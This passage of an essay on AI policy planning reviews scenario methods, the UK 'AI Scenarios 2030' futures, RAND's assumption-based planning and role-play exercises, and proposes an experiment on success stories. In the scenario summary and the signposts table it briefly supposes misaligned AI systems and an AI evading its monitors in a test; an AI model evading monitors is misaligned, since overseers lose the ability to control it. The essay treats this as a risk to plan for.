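One remedy is to explain more than one outcome. Hirt and Markman found in three experiments that people became less biased towards an outcome after they had also explained a different one. The second outcome didn't have to be the opposite of the first, but it had to be plausible, so adding an absurd alternative ending to a success story would be of little use. Explaining a second outcome seems to reduce bias by prompting people to think of further possibilities.

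Litchfield and Fan (2007), in *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation*, had people consider a fast-food manager's complaint that employees kept stealing food. Those who developed more than one explanation produced better alternatives and were more willing to wait and gather information. But having several good explanations could make people feel they didn't need more data. Litchfield and Fan noted that rigorous studies of scenario planning, the business practice of preparing for several futures, were scarce.

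The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) gives officials five futures that differ in how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how secure it is, how widely people use it, what happens to jobs and how well countries cooperate. In "Slow Burn", progress slows and AI causes less disruption than expected. Progress is also slower in "Open Frontier", but more people use AI and the harm is hard to contain with security measures. Progress continues in both "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", but workers do much better in the first. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at almost every mental task, and misaligned systems pose severe risks while countries race each other.

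The five futures leave out anything the UK government might do, so that officials can add a policy to each one and ask what it would change. This avoids a common fault of success stories, in which the writer arranges the world to suit the policy. But it also means that none of the five shows how to reach a good outcome.

The Government Office for Science gives no probabilities either, so working in four of the five futures doesn't mean a policy has an 80% chance of working. The one future where it fails could also be "Take-Off", the most dangerous. Departments across the British government have used the previous set of scenarios to test policies, which shows that officials find them useful but not that their policies have improved.

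The way planners choose a set of scenarios can also distort judgement. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, built its scenarios from nine yes-or-no questions about AI, which allow 512 combinations. Its researchers discarded combinations they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest. For example, they left out futures in which anyone can download powerful models but nobody misuses them on a large scale. They did so because they considered misuse more relevant to policymakers, not because they thought such futures unlikely. That is a reasonable way to choose what to prepare for, but someone who read the finished set as a sample of likely futures would overestimate the danger.

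Planners who consider one uncertainty at a time don't have to choose combinations of them, but they can miss how the uncertainties interact. Convergence Analysis gives the example of a planner who would generally prefer AGI to arrive later, but might prefer it sooner if alignment turned out to be easy, because people would get the benefits earlier.

### Signposts and hedges

RAND, an American research organisation, developed a method called assumption-based planning for the US Army. It starts with an existing plan instead of a set of futures. The planners list the plan's assumptions and pick out those that could plausibly become false and are load-bearing, meaning that the plan fails if they are false. For each one, they choose a signpost, which is an observable sign that the assumption is failing. They also look for shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold, and hedging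 actions, which prepare for its failure.

The table applies the method to three of Plan A's assumptions. The signposts and actions are illustrations, not RAND's.

| Assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI needs a huge number of chips | The computing needed to match an existing model falls faster than an agreed rate | Steer research towards large training runs | Draft rules for restricting the most dangerous research |
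| China prefers a tie to losing the race | Its negotiators reject any inspection of data centres | Regulate American companies first, to show that the offer is serious | Write those regulations so that they reduce risk without a deal |
| People can control AIs as capable as the best humans | A weaker AI evades its monitors in a realistic test | Pay for better monitoring | Agree in advance to pause at a lower level |

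Setting signposts that would show a plan is failing deals with some of the faults of stories. It separates the assumptions that matter from the decorative details and gives people a reason to look for evidence of failure. It also makes that evidence harder for officials to explain away, provided they agree on the signposts before they have an interest in ignoring them. A signpost without an exact threshold is of little use, because supporters of the plan can always say that the situation isn't bad enough yet.

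The method doesn't estimate how likely the plan is to work and can't protect against an assumption that nobody notices. Writing a story may help planners notice such assumptions. The AI Futures Project realised that its deal needed better inspection technology only when it tried to describe how the deal would happen. So a planner could write the story first, list the assumptions it reveals, and then use a premortem to look for others.

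### Letting other people play the opponents

In role-played exercises, such as those the AI Futures Project runs, the writer no longer controls the opponents. Avin reviews many ways to explore the future of AI and suggests that participatory methods, including role-play, may be the most promising. Experts working alone can produce good arguments, but their predictions tend to be poor, partly because each sees only part of the problem and trends interact in unexpected ways. Avin's interest in role-play led to Intelligence Rising, a game about the development of AI.

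Avin wants such exercises to be realistic, combine several kinds of expertise and use data. But even a good exercise produces only one course of events. Players who spend a day fighting an imaginary war over data centres may find that war easier to imagine afterwards, and so think it more likely. Repeating the exercise with different players should help, because people can then see which events recur and which depended on one person's choices.

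### How to test success stories

No published study appears to have measured whether success stories improve AI policy. The experiments described here involved passwords, torpedoes, theses and sports results, and most measured confidence or the number of reasons people gave. A better test would measure whether people who write success stories make better plans than people who spend the same time another way.

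Researchers could give teams of policy staff disguised versions of old technology policies with known results, such as inspection schemes and bans on dangerous products. They would randomly assign each team to write a success story, conduct a premortem, list and test the policy's assumptions, or simply discuss the policy. Each team would then revise the policy and estimate the chance that each part would work. Judges who didn't know which method a team had used would count the real problems it had found and rate its changes. The researchers would also compare the teams' probabilities with what happened.

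With 25 teams of five using each method, or 500 participants in total, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two methods as large as the one Keysor and colleagues reported. Detecting a difference half as large would require about 2,000 participants, although researchers could reduce the cost by starting with individuals instead of teams.

Old policies are only a partial substitute for AI, so the teams should also work on a current proposal and make predictions that researchers can check within a year, such as whether a bill will pass or a company will meet a safety deadline. If the story writers found the most problems but gave the least accurate probabilities, a government could ask one team to write the story and another, which hadn't read it, to estimate the chance of each step.
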